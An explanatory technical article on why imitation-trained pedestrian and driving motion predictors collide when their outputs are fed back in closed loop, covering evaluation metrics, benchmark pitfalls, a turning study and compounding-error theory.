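# Why motion predictors trained on safe behaviour collide in closed loop, and how negative examples help

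## How motion predictors are trained and used

Motion prediction means forecasting where people, vehicles and other moving agents will go in the next few seconds, based on where they have just been. Self-driving cars need these forecasts to anticipate the traffic around them, mobile robots need them to get through crowds, and building designers use similar models to simulate evacuations. Older methods computed paths from hand-written rules of attraction and repulsion. Neural networks have largely replaced them over the past decade, because a network trained on recorded movement usually comes closer to the paths people take. Although the people and drivers in the recordings almost never collide, the networks that imitate them still produce collisions, especially when a model's own outputs become its next inputs.

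### Positions in, positions out

A motion predictor is a model that takes the recent positions of agents and outputs either their future positions or the next movement of one agent. Pedestrian predictors are usually tested on two datasets, ETH and UCY. Together these contain 54.5 minutes of video from raised cameras and 2,206 pedestrians, according to *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (Finet, Da Silva Martins and colleagues, 2025). The recordings give each person's position as two coordinates at steps of 0.4 seconds. *Social NCE* (Liu, Yan and Alahi, 2020), a paper about making predictors collide less, uses the typical setting, in which the model receives 8 steps (3.2 seconds) and has to output the next 12 (4.8 seconds) for everyone in the scene.

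Driving datasets pose the same problem on a larger scale. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a benchmark from the robotaxi company Waymo. Models receive a map and 1.1 seconds of history at ten steps a second, and must generate the next 8 seconds of motion for up to 128 cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

Most of these models have two halves. An encoder $f$ compresses the observed scene into a list of numbers $h^i$ for agent $i$, and a decoder $g$ turns that list into a path:

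$$h^i = f(s_{1:t},\, i), \qquad \hat{s}^{\,i}_{t+1:T} = g(h^i)$$

Here $s_{1:t}$ stands for everyone's positions up to the present step $t$, and the hat marks a prediction. *Human Trajectory Forecasting in Crowds* (Kothari, Kreiss and Alahi, 2020) describes pedestrian models in which the encoder takes in the pedestrian's velocity and a summary of the neighbours at each step. The summary can be a grid of 16 by 16 cells around the pedestrian, each 0.6 metres wide, with every neighbour's relative velocity entered in the cell where that neighbour stands. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, combines the velocity and the summary. The decoder then outputs a probability distribution over the next velocity, described by a mean, a spread in each direction and a correlation.

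A predictor of this kind outputs only one path, with varying precision. But a person can walk the same way for 3.2 seconds and then pass on either the left or the right, so many newer models output several candidate paths, called modes. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) describes the typical design, in which the decoder produces $K$ separate codes and a small network turns each one into a trajectory with a confidence score.

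Models also differ in how they treat the neighbours' futures, and this matters a good deal for collisions. Suppose the model has observed everyone up to step $o$, has predicted as far as step $p$, and now needs agent $i$'s position at step $p+1$. Liu and colleagues write the two options as follows, with $-i$ for all the other agents:

$$\text{independent: } \hat{s}^{\,i}_{p+1} = f(s^{i}_{1:p},\, s^{-i}_{1:o}) \qquad\quad \text{joint: } \hat{s}^{\,i}_{p+1} = f(s^{i}_{1:p},\, s^{-i}_{1:p})$$

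In independent prediction, the model uses the neighbours' last observed history at every step. Suppose two people walk towards each other from six metres apart, each at 1.2 metres a second. They meet after two and a half seconds, around the sixth predicted step, but the model is still using each person's starting position to predict the other's motion. If it predicts that one will step to their left and the other to their right, both end up on the same side of the path, and the later inputs don't include the conflict. Joint prediction moves everyone forward one step, then computes the next step from the updated scene. Two well-known models, Social-STGCNN and Trajectron++, predict independently. This makes training and prediction faster, but Liu and colleagues blame it for high collision rates late in the forecast.

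"Joint" also has a second meaning in this literature. A joint model can be one that outputs a probability for each combination of the agents' paths, whereas a marginal model gives each agent its own list of paths. *From Marginal to Joint Predictions* (2025) describes a simple way to build combinations from marginal lists by multiplying the confidence scores and keeping the highest products. This can rank incompatible paths highest. If two cars reach a junction and the model gives each a 0.6 chance of going first and 0.4 of waiting, the top combination has both going first (0.36), ahead of the two combinations in which one goes and the other waits (0.24 each). The paper also describes an alternative, which is to score whole scenes during training so that the model learns to output groups of paths that belong together.

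### Copying the expert

The standard way to train any of these models is behaviour cloning, which is supervised training to reproduce an expert's next action or path from recorded states. The expert is the agent that was recorded, which may be a pedestrian, a driver or, in simulation, another program.

Two losses dominate. Squared error measures how far the predicted positions $\hat{s}_t$ lie from the recorded ones $s_t$, squares the distances and averages them. Korbmacher, Dang and Tordeux (2023), in *Predicting pedestrian trajectories at different densities*, trained their networks this way. The other is negative log-likelihood, for models that output probabilities. Hwang, Om and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-ERD*, a paper on simulated traffic, use it in a form that, for one recorded trajectory of $T$ steps, comes to

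$$L(\theta) = -\big[\log p_\theta(s_1 \mid \mathcal{H}_0) + \log p_\theta(s_2 \mid \mathcal{H}_1) + \dots + \log p_\theta(s_T \mid \mathcal{H}_{T-1})\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters and $\mathcal{H}_t$ is the recent history at step $t$ plus the map. Training minimises the average of this over all the recorded trajectories. The loss is small when the model gave high probability to what the expert did next. If the model outputs a Gaussian of fixed width, this amounts to squared error again, up to constants.

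Squared error is known to favour the average of the recorded paths, even when that average is unsafe. Suppose recorded walkers pass a pillar one metre to the left half the time and one metre to the right otherwise. A model that always predicts "left" is right in half the cases and two metres off in the rest, so its average squared error is 2. A model that predicts a path straight into the pillar is always one metre off, so its error is 1 and training favours it. Finet and colleagues warn of such "averaged" outputs from models that give only one path. Predicting a single Gaussian barely helps, because its centre is still on the pillar and only its spread is wider. Multi-path models avoid most of this problem with a winner-takes-all rule. As Yadav, Bohn and Meisen (2026) summarise it in *Rectify, Don't Regret*, training corrects the confidence scores and only the candidate path closest to the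 recorded one.

Neither loss accounts for collisions. A prediction that is off by 20 centimetres towards a neighbour has the same squared error as one that is off by 20 centimetres in the opposite direction. Kothari and colleagues note that the usual training minimises displacement error and leaves the model to learn collision avoidance implicitly.

In the training formula, the history $\mathcal{H}_t$ comes from the recording at every step, which is called teacher forcing. Even if the model's prediction for step 9 is half a metre off, the input for predicting step 10 contains the true position at step 9. In use, no recording of the future exists, so the prediction for step 9 becomes part of the input for step 10, both predictions become part of the input for step 11, and so on. From the ninth predicted step onwards, an eight-step window contains only the model's own predictions. Most of the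 closed-loop problems start with this mismatch between the inputs in training and in use, which is a case of covariate shift.

Many driving models output the whole path in a single pass rather than step by step, so no prediction feeds into another within one forecast. The feedback problem still arises when something acts on the forecast and the model has to predict again.

### Where the loop closes

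In open loop, a model predicts only from recorded inputs, so its predictions never affect its later inputs. In closed loop, its predictions are executed or fed back to it, so they affect what it receives next. A trajectory produced in closed loop is called a rollout.

Montali and colleagues show the difference in a few lines of pseudocode, because the rules of their challenge depend on it. At each of 80 steps, the valid program computes every agent's next position from all positions so far, including simulated ones. The invalid program computes each agent's full 8 seconds from the recorded history alone, then combines the results. The two simulations can look similar, but in the invalid one no car can brake in response to something another car does after the start.

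The mildest closed loop is the recurrent forecast. The joint pedestrian models of Kothari and colleagues use recorded positions up to the last observed step, and everybody's predicted positions after that. They predict the first of the 12 steps from recordings alone and the other 11 partly from their own output. The forecast doesn't change anything in the real street, so Montali and colleagues class forecasting as an open-loop task, while Liu and colleagues use the term "closed-loop prediction". The wider meaning of "closed loop" is more useful for discussing collisions, because an error in step 9 makes the input for step 10 wrong even if nobody walks the predicted path.

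Developers of self-driving cars often use motion predictors to build simulated traffic agents that react to the car under test. The agents in Hwang and colleagues' simulator plan 20 steps (2 seconds) ahead, execute the first 5, and then plan again, so an 8-second rollout takes 16 rounds of planning. The time between one plan and the next is the replanning period, here half a second. *CrashDiffuser* (2026), a system that steers one simulated car into another to create test cases, also plans 20 steps ahead but executes 10.

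A shorter replanning period can make a model trained in open loop perform worse, even though the agent works from fresher information. Montali and colleagues ran Waymo's Wayformer predictor as a simulated agent that always took its most likely path. It scored 0.575 for realism, where higher is better, when it replanned twice a second, but only 0.338 when it replanned ten times a second. The score combines nine measurements, and collisions are only one of them, but the size of the drop suggests that feedback itself does harm.

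In the third use, the model's output controls a robot or car, which executes the first part of its own predicted path, observes the scene again and replans. Yadav and colleagues test car predictors this way with replanning periods of 6, 2 and 0.5 seconds. Their predictions are 6 seconds long, so at the longest setting the car follows one prediction to its end without feedback. The other vehicles in these tests repeat their recorded paths whatever the car does, a method called log replay. This takes little compute but is a little unfair as a test, because real drivers give way. As Montali and colleagues note, replayed drivers look far more aggressive than the people who were recorded. Liu and colleagues use a smaller version of the same task, in which a simulated robot has to reach a goal across a space with five simulated pedestrians. The robot learned by behaviour cloning from 5,000 episodes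 of a competent navigation program.

### What the recordings leave out

The simplest reason recordings contain so few collisions is that the experts are good at avoiding them. Liu and colleagues plotted the distances between the robot and pedestrians under their expert program, and very short distances almost never occurred.

Near misses are also rare in real traffic. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs for rare and difficult situations. Their automatic filter kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1%, and human reviewers accepted roughly 30% of that, leaving about 0.03% of the total. The share of near misses is smaller still, because the accepted scenes also include roadworks and furniture on the road.

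Processing may make close calls even rarer in the data. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (Zhang, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compares Waymo's public dataset with helicopter video of driverless taxis in Phoenix, and finds that the dataset has too few short gaps between vehicles and too little abrupt braking. The researchers point out that Waymo's software smooths each track using later frames, which would make a sudden stop look more gradual. The comparison can't isolate that cause, because the Phoenix video dates from 2023, while the Waymo data dates from before 2021 and includes other cities and older driving software. Still, people who want crashes with complete trajectories usually have to create them. *CrashDiffuser* reports that public near-crash data was too limited, and uses a program to turn 1,314 ordinary Waymo scenes into 441 usable collisions.

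Recordings sometimes appear to contain collisions, but most of these are doubtful. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023) reports that about 2% of the recorded paths in nuScenes, another driving dataset, overlapped an obstacle in the usual collision check. It attributes this to the check's coarse grid, which has cells half a metre wide.

A model with the right inputs can learn some collision avoidance from safe recordings, which are full of people stepping aside, slowing down and following one another. On a synthetic benchmark, Kothari and colleagues compared predictors that differed in how they took in information about neighbours. The predicted paths collided in 19.0% of cases with no such information, 2.2% with the relative-velocity grid and 0.6% with their best design. None of these three predictors had a collision term in its loss. Collisions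 are harder to avoid in real crowds. *Revisiting Numerical Forecasting Models for Language-Based Trajectory Prediction*, from October 2026, lists five published predictors with collision rates between 2.2% and 3.0% on ETH and UCY.

The recordings don't show what happens when avoidance fails. They show pedestrians who start to turn three metres before an oncoming stranger, but hardly ever one who is 30 centimetres away and has to recover. A model that drifts into that position has almost no expert behaviour to copy, and no negative examples (examples marked as behaviour to avoid) from which to learn that the position is bad. This raises the question of what a model can learn about avoiding collisions from data that contain none, and what it has to learn from other sources.

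## Measuring collisions when predictions are fed back

It helps to confirm that a particular predictor fails in closed loop before asking what its safe training data lacks. The usual benchmark tables don't show this because they rank models on open-loop performance, so a tester has to run the model in closed loop and count failures such as collisions.

### The basic measures

Displacement error is the distance between predicted and recorded positions. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean over all $T$ predicted steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) uses only the last step:

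$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{s}_t - s_t\rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{s}_T - s_T\rVert$$

Collision rate is the share of test cases in which a predicted or executed path overlaps another agent. For pedestrians, a simple check treats each body as a disc and counts a collision when two centres are closer than the sum of the radii. For cars, the check treats each car as a rectangle seen from above and counts a collision when two rectangles overlap. Off-road rate is the share of cases in which the car leaves the drivable area.

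A predicted path can have a tiny displacement error and still lead to a collision. Suppose a recorded pedestrian walks straight past somebody standing 80 centimetres to the side. Each body has a radius of 30 centimetres, so they collide if their centres are less than 60 centimetres apart. A model predicts 12 steps and gets nine exactly right, but the three steps around the moment of passing are 10, 25 and 10 centimetres too close to the standing person. The ADE is 45/12, or just under 4 centimetres, and the FDE is zero. But at the middle of those three steps the centres are only 55 centimetres apart, so the two people collide. A second model shifts the whole path one metre sideways, away from the standing person. This avoids the collision, but the ADE is more than 25 times larger.

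In a larger test, *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) ran 83 planners (programs that choose a car's path) through a closed-loop simulator and found almost no correlation between average displacement error (ADE) and the closed-loop score.

Unlike time to collision, collision rate doesn't distinguish a model that keeps two metres clear from one that misses by a hand's width. *MORE* (2026), a paper on driving models, uses time to collision to mean the time until two agents would touch if both kept their present speed and heading. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres a second has a time to collision of 4 seconds. Testers set a threshold and count how often the model's time to collision falls below it. In *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object that a fixed threshold doesn't suit every situation, and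 they train a continuous risk score instead. Time to collision also misses some close calls. Two cars travelling side by side at the same speed, 30 centimetres apart, have no time to collision because they aren't closing on each other.

### Running the test

To set a baseline, the tester takes one forecast for each of a fixed set of recorded starting scenes, executes it to the end without feedback, and counts the collisions. The model then runs in closed loop from the same scenes, with the same horizon, body sizes and behaviour from everyone else. The tester must report the horizon with the result. Liu and colleagues, for example, counted collisions over only the first four predicted steps for two of their models.

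If feedback is causing the collisions, the collision rate should change with the replanning period. At least three periods are worth testing, because replanning more often lowers the rate by providing fresher information but raises it by letting more errors accumulate. In one test by Yadav and colleagues, the rate fell when the period dropped from 6 seconds to 2, then rose well above its 6-second level at half a second. Testing only the two longer periods would have made feedback look harmless.

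The next step is to plot collisions against the time since the rollout began. A cumulative curve can only rise, so the comparison should use its slope, such as the share of runs still collision-free at second 3 that collide before second 4. This rate will be high from the start if the model misreads scenes from the outset, but will start low and climb if errors are building up. Yadav and colleagues plotted collisions over time for two training methods with half-second replanning. The curves were indistinguishable for the first 1.5 seconds and 1.7 percentage points apart at 6 seconds. The baseline needs its own curve because the risky moment in a recorded scene may come late, for instance when the car reaches a junction in the fifth second.

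The tester measures the distance to the nearest agent at every step of the rollouts and compares a histogram of these distances with a histogram of the same distances in the recordings. The comparison shows covariate shift directly, even in runs without a collision.

Liu and colleagues made this comparison for their crowd-navigating robot over 500 test episodes. The cloned policy was around 1 metre from people less often than the expert program, and much more often within 0.5 metres, where the expert almost never went. Both started from the same distribution of positions, so the cloned robot's own movements must have taken it there. Their contrastive training removed most of the extra time at close range. Such a histogram pools all frames, so a few episodes in which the robot gets stuck beside somebody could inflate the count of short distances. Counting how many episodes ever come within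 half a metre guards against that.

### NAVSIM and live simulators

Developers mostly compare camera-based driving models on NAVSIM, a benchmark with about 12,000 test scenes according to *Latent-WAM++* (2026). The model receives real camera images, the car's speed and recent motion, and a command such as "left". It outputs a path for the next 4 seconds. A simulator then drives the car along that path without running the model again.

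Cao and colleagues introduced the second version of the benchmark. Its score, the extended predictive driver model score (EPDMS), multiplies four penalties by a weighted average:

$$\text{EPDMS} = \text{NC}\cdot\text{DAC}\cdot\text{DDC}\cdot\text{TLC}\cdot\frac{5\,\text{EP}+5\,\text{TTC}+2\,\text{LK}+2\,\text{HC}+2\,\text{EC}}{16}$$

The penalties cover at-fault collisions (NC), leaving the drivable area (DAC), driving the wrong way (DDC) and running red lights (TLC). Each is 1 for a path with no violation and 0 for a serious violation, and NC and DDC can also be ½. The average includes progress along the route (EP), time to collision (TTC), lane keeping (LK) and two measures of comfort. History comfort (HC) measures how smooth the motion is. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) explains that extended comfort (EC) compares successive plans and penalises sudden differences in acceleration or jerk.

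A path that makes 80% of the possible progress, fails the time-to-collision check and passes everything else scores (4 + 0 + 6)/16, or 0.625. If it also leads to an at-fault collision with another car, it scores zero. *MORE* notes a smaller penalty for hitting a static object, and with NC at ½ the same path would score 0.31. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

A filter also gives the model full marks on a rule if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene. This avoids penalising the model for crossing into the opposite lane to get round an obstacle, although Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it can hide real failures. *DriveFuture* (2026) reports separate scores from before and after a correction to this filter, so scores in a table that mixes the two versions may not be comparable.

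The first version of NAVSIM stopped after one path. The second adds a crude test of recovery. Before any model runs, the benchmark's software renders camera views from positions around the place where the human driver was 4 seconds later, up to 2 metres to either side. The model plans again from each view, and each plan gets its own EPDMS, $s_2^i$. The final score is

$$s = s_1 \sum_i \hat{w}^i s_2^i, \qquad w^i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x^i-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

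where $s_1$ is the score of the first path, $\hat{x}$ is where that path ended, $x^i$ is the position of view $i$, and $\hat{w}^i$ is $w^i$ after scaling so that the weights add up to 1. With the default $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, a view half a metre from $\hat{x}$ has a raw weight of 0.29, and a view one metre away has less than 0.01.

Cao and colleagues found that a planner called LTF scored much worse when the car was moved off the path the human drove. LTF scored 62.3 on the original views, 61.0 on rendered copies of them, and 44.2 on rendered views from the displaced positions. Rendering artefacts can't explain much of that last drop, because LTF's road perception was almost equally accurate in both sets of rendered views.

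Across the 83 planners, the two-stage score matched the closed-loop score well, with a correlation of 0.89 against 0.83 for a single stage, and the test needs about a sixth as many runs of the model. But the planners in this comparison received perfect information about the scene, and the closed-loop score came from another simulator, not real driving. Many papers also leave out the second stage. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) confirms that EPDMS on the common test set, navtest, uses only one stage. The two-stage set, navhard, is much harder. The planner DrivoR has scored about 90 on navtest and 54.5 on navhard.

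Even with two stages, the model never receives a view produced by its own path, as it would in a live closed loop. *HUGSIM* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) is a simulator that reconstructs real streets in 3D and renders new camera images from wherever the car has moved, so early errors carry over into later steps. At each step, it computes a score similar to EPDMS, with collisions and drivable area as multipliers. It then averages these scores and multiplies the result by the share of the route that the car completed.

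HUGSIM has its own bias. Some of its cars follow a simple car-following rule, some replay recordings, and some are programmed to drive close to the car under test. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 81% of the 436 scenarios contain inserted vehicles. The human's recorded drive, which can't react to those vehicles, scored 0.88 when replayed in the scenarios without them and 0.15 in the rest. A low HUGSIM score may therefore reflect poor handling of attacking cars more than drifting off course.

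### Good scores, failed turns

Gao and colleagues published their study in November 2026 after noticing that driving models with near-human NAVSIM scores couldn't reliably make a 90-degree turn. They collected 269 turns from three live simulators: 57 from AlpaSim, 113 from Odyssey and 99 from HUGSIM. On HUGSIM, each model drove every turn from eight slightly different starts, such as half a metre to one side or three degrees off in heading. A turn counts as failed if the car causes a collision, leaves the road, doesn't take the turn, stalls or never reaches the junction.

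| Model | NAVSIM (EPDMS, navtest) | AlpaSim turns passed | Odyssey turns passed | HUGSIM turns passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | – | 4% | 9% | 57% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | – | 66% | 28% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| The study's own model | 88.7 | 76% | 56% | 47% |
| Replay of the human drive | 94.5 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

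On NAVSIM's own turning scenes, the four released models with a score planned an acceptable turn 86–95% of the time. This is partly because the car is already turning at the start of about half of those scenes, and every model continued the turn.

Only about a tenth of the failures were at-fault collisions with other vehicles. In most, the car left the road or hit something beside it, so the study provides good evidence about drift but weaker evidence about avoiding traffic. Inside junctions, garage's plans strayed more than a metre from the human path in 2–3% of frames when it planned from the human driver's recorded positions, and in 12% when it planned from positions it had driven to itself.

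The researchers also intervened directly by taking turns that a model normally passed and rotating the car by 4 degrees at the junction entry. When they rotated the car towards the side where the model was vulnerable, garage failed 3 of 17 turns, the study's own model 5 of 27, and WA-JEPA 14 of 44. Moving the car sideways by 5 centimetres caused one failure in 176 runs. In the opposite experiment, they took failed turns and rotated each plan by the car's heading error, usually a degree or two. This rescued 36 of 71 turns, while rotations of the same size in random directions rescued 3.

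They then tried to correct the fault by training, starting from an open-source lane-keeping model. Training on human driving logs raised its pass rate on AlpaSim from 19% to 51%. A second stage used DAgger (dataset aggregation), in which the current model drives, a teacher labels the states it reaches with the correct path, and those states are added to the training data. The pass rate then rose to 76%. This stage also added a rule-based speed controller, but removing the controller didn't measurably change the turns. Leaving out the states from the model's own driving lowered the pass rate by 9 to 15 points on each of the three simulators.

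They then added recovery data, made by deliberately pushing the car off its line and labelling the way back. The model learned to undo such pushes, passing 23 of the 27 turns in which it was pushed, while a control trained equally long without the new data passed 14. On the turns it drove unaided, it improved in none of the simulators, and its pass rate on HUGSIM was 17 percentage points lower than the control's. The model had learned to rely on the navigation route to find its way back, and on Odyssey that route often lies outside the lane.

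A variant with deliberately inaccurate routes gained 8 to 9 points on Odyssey, but most of the gain came from the extra training, as shown by a control trained for just as long with no new data. Such a control is worth looking for when judging a claimed repair.

DAgger helped much more than the recovery data here, but the recovery data were added on top of DAgger and could only fix the failures that remained. The results therefore don't show how well recovery data would work alone. Most of the variants also had only one training run.

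### Ways the numbers mislead

Replayed drivers never give way, so log replay can count collisions they cause against the model. Gao and colleagues often saw replayed cars on AlpaSim rear-end cars driven by cautious models. They excluded collisions that replayed vehicles caused, along with some other contacts in traffic, which removed up to a third of a model's turns. Reactive traffic can instead make a bad model look safe, when the surrounding cars brake for its every mistake. It's best to report results from both kinds of traffic and say who was at fault in the collisions.

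Models that output several candidate paths are often given a best-of-$k$ score, which uses only the candidate closest to the recording. In one nuScenes test by Yadav and colleagues, the best of five endpoints was 2.1 metres off on average, while a single prediction was 7.1 metres off. A car can follow only one path and has to choose it before the future is known. Collisions should therefore be counted on the path the model would follow, because the other four candidates could run into a wall without affecting the best-of-five error.

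A small change in the assumed body size can determine whether a test counts a collision. The standing person in the earlier example gets hit if each body has a radius of 30 centimetres, but not if the radius is 25. Pedestrian recordings often contain only positions, so the tester has to choose a body size. Argoverse 2, a driving dataset, lacks exact dimensions for individual vehicles, so Yadav and colleagues had to use the average for each class. A good safeguard is to run the same collision check on the recordings. If it finds collisions among people who didn't collide, the sizes or the check are wrong.

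Some projects use one safety score for both training and testing. In *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for paths that were within a metre of the expert's (by ADE) but had an EPDMS of zero, and trained their model to avoid them. They then reported an improved EPDMS on different scenes, but the model may partly have learned the quirks of the scoring rule. They also ran the model on HUGSIM without further training, where it scored 30.6 against 27.2 for a comparable model. This result is more convincing, even though HUGSIM's score is partly based on NAVSIM's.

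Luo and colleagues point out that a model can also bring its collision rate to zero in Waymo's simulation challenge by never moving. EPDMS only partly discourages this. A car that stays still on a clear road gets nothing for progress, but if it passes every other check it still scores 11/16, or 0.69. On HUGSIM it would score zero, because it completes none of the route. In the turning study, Alpamayo 1.5 had the fewest at-fault collisions with vehicles on HUGSIM, at 2% of starts, but it stalled in 30% of starts.

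### How many episodes are enough

Collisions are rare events, so small tests say little about them. Suppose a model collides in 15 of 500 independent episodes, which is 3%. The usual 95% interval is

$$0.03 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.03\times 0.97}{500}} \approx 0.03 \pm 0.015$$

so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5% to 4.5%. If a second model collides in 10 of 500, the difference is 1 point, with a margin of about 1.9 points either way. That doesn't establish that the second model is safer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 3% and 2%, a tester would need about 3,800 episodes per model, or somewhat fewer if both models drive the same scenes and the tester compares them pair by pair.

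Zero collisions in 500 episodes doesn't prove that a model is safe either, because its true collision rate could still be 0.6%. A model with a collision rate of $p$ per episode completes 500 episodes without a collision with probability $(1-p)^{500}$, which is about 5% when $p$ is 0.006.

These calculations assume that the episodes are independent, which they often aren't. In the turning study, UniAD's 57% pass rate on HUGSIM comes from 688 scored starts. The margin of error would be under 4 points if those starts were independent, but they come from only 22 places in 21 scenes, and a model that fails at a junction from one start is likely to fail there from others. Gao and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole scenes, which gave an interval from 42% to 72%. By that measure, the 688 starts carry about as much information as 42 independent ones, and only 4 of the 21 possible pairs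 of models differ by more than chance could explain.

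## Why feedback breaks the usual guarantee of supervised learning

A model can predict recorded motion well and still fail in closed loop, even if it is complex enough for the task and has not memorised its training data. *An Invitation to Imitation*, a textbook chapter, describes an example. A person drove a car round the track of a video game, and a linear model learned to predict the steering angle from the screen image. The model fitted the steering well, and its error on held-out images was close to its training error. It still left the track three or four times a lap, and recording more driving did not fix this. The held-out error was a fair measure of the model's accuracy only on the images that a competent human driver sees.

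### What the guarantee covers

Supervised learning normally assumes that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same fixed distribution, in training and in use. Held-out error is then a good estimate of error in use. If a model gets 100 of 10,000 held-out examples wrong, its error rate on fresh examples very probably lies between 0.8% and 1.2%. If each prediction is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, the expected number of mistakes over $T$ predictions is $T\epsilon$.

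Losing independence does fairly little harm. It widens the interval, as with the repeated starts in the turning study, but expected counts add even when the events are dependent. The expected total is therefore still $T\epsilon$, as long as every input comes from the distribution used to measure $\epsilon$.

In closed loop, the model's inputs no longer come from the training distribution. From the second step onwards, they include the model's own movements, which differ a little from the expert's in ways that depend on the model. Two models with the same held-out error can therefore receive quite different inputs.

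Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, express the mismatch as two minimisation problems. Write $\pi$ for the model and $\pi^*$ for the expert. Let $d_{\pi^*}$ be the distribution of states over $T$ steps when the expert acts, $d_\pi$ the distribution when the model acts, and $\ell(s,\pi)$ the model's loss in state $s$. Behaviour cloning solves the first problem, and closed-loop use calls for the second:

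$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi^*}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big] \qquad\qquad \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi}}\big[\ell(s,\pi)\big]$$

The distribution on the left is fixed, so one dataset works for every candidate model. The distribution on the right depends on $\pi$, so every change to the model also changes the states on which it should be judged. Ross and colleagues point out that developers usually can't compute $d_\pi$ and can only sample it by running the model. The problem on the right can also be non-convex (it may have several separate minima) even when the loss in each state is convex.

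Recordings alone aren't enough even to evaluate the expression on the right, because it depends on what the expert would do in states that the model reached, which the expert may never have visited.

### How one mistake can cost T steps

To measure the damage, Ross and colleagues give every step a cost between 0 and 1 and write $J(\pi)$ for the expected total over $T$ steps. Their Theorem 2.1 comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. If the model disagrees with the expert with probability $\epsilon$, averaged over the expert's states, then

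$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The proof is short when the expert always acts the same way in the same state. Suppose the model and the expert start in the same state and face the same chance events, so that they pass through the same states until their actions differ. Let $\epsilon_t$ be the probability that the model errs at step $t$ in the state the expert would be in. These probabilities average $\epsilon$ over the $T$ steps, so they add up to $T\epsilon$. The probability that the model makes its first mistake at step $t$ is at most $\epsilon_t$. After that mistake, the model may reach states the expert would not, where $\epsilon$ doesn't measure its errors, so the proof uses the worst case, a cost of 1 at every remaining step. This adds at most $T$ to the total cost, and the probability of any mistake is at most $T\epsilon$, so the expected extra cost is at most $T^2\epsilon$.

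*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) spells out the same argument for a model that errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step and never recovers from its first mistake. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, and the model is then lost for $T-t+1$ steps, counting step $t$ itself. With a 1% error rate, the model is lost for an average of 0.75 steps in a 12-step run and 25.3 steps in an 80-step run.

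Ross and colleagues call their bound tight because there are problems where a model with error $\epsilon$ incurs an extra cost that grows with $T^2$. This shows that such a model can exist, but not that behaviour cloning would produce it. Rajaraman and colleagues show that, in the 2010 paper's example, behaviour cloning learns to act perfectly from a single demonstration. Later work has also found conditions under which the quadratic growth disappears. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) cites one such result, for models that can represent the expert accurately.

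The theorem is also better suited to discrete choices, such as whether to brake, because it counts mistakes. A predictor that outputs coordinates is never exactly right, so if every error counts as a mistake, its $\epsilon$ is 1 and the bound is useless. Counting only errors above some threshold gives a sensible $\epsilon$, but the smaller errors can still carry the model away from the expert's states, so the proof no longer holds without changes.

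### A predictor that copies its own output

In a footnote, Ross and colleagues quote an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which the mistakes can be counted exactly. Suppose a predictor must report at every step which side a pedestrian will take when passing an oncoming stranger, and each pedestrian always keeps to the same side. In training, the input is the correct answer for the previous step. The predictor copies this input but flips it with probability $\epsilon$, so its error rate on recorded inputs is exactly $\epsilon$.

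In use, the predictor copies its own previous output. Let $p_t$ be the probability that its output is wrong at step $t$, with $p_0 = 0$ because the last observed side is correct. An output is wrong if the previous one was right and the predictor flipped it, or if the previous one was wrong and the predictor left it alone:

$$p_t = \epsilon(1-p_{t-1}) + (1-\epsilon)p_{t-1} = \epsilon + (1-2\epsilon)\,p_{t-1}$$

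The solution is $p_t = \tfrac12\big(1-(1-2\epsilon)^t\big)$. Adding this up over $T$ steps, with the usual formula for a geometric series, gives the expected number of mistakes in the footnote:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t = \frac{T}{2} - \frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon} + \frac12$$

The table shows the result for a 1% error rate over the 12 steps of a typical pedestrian forecast and the 80 steps of Waymo's simulation challenge. The column for a model that never recovers shows how many steps it spends lost.

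| Steps | If every input were correct ($T\epsilon$) | Copying its own output | Lost after the first mistake | Upper bound ($T^2\epsilon$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 1.44 |
| 80 | 0.8 | 20.4 | 25.3 | 64 |

The chance of a wrong output rises from 1% at the first step to 11% at the twelfth and 40% at the eightieth, then levels off towards 50%. The expected total number of mistakes grows close to quadratically at first, so doubling the horizon from 12 steps to 24 multiplies it by 3.6.

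The predictor performs its task equally well throughout the rollout, flipping 1% of its inputs at step 80 just as at step 1. But by step 80 its input no longer reliably matches the truth. Each input is still a plain "left" or "right", as in training, so a monitor that checks for unusual inputs would miss this failure.

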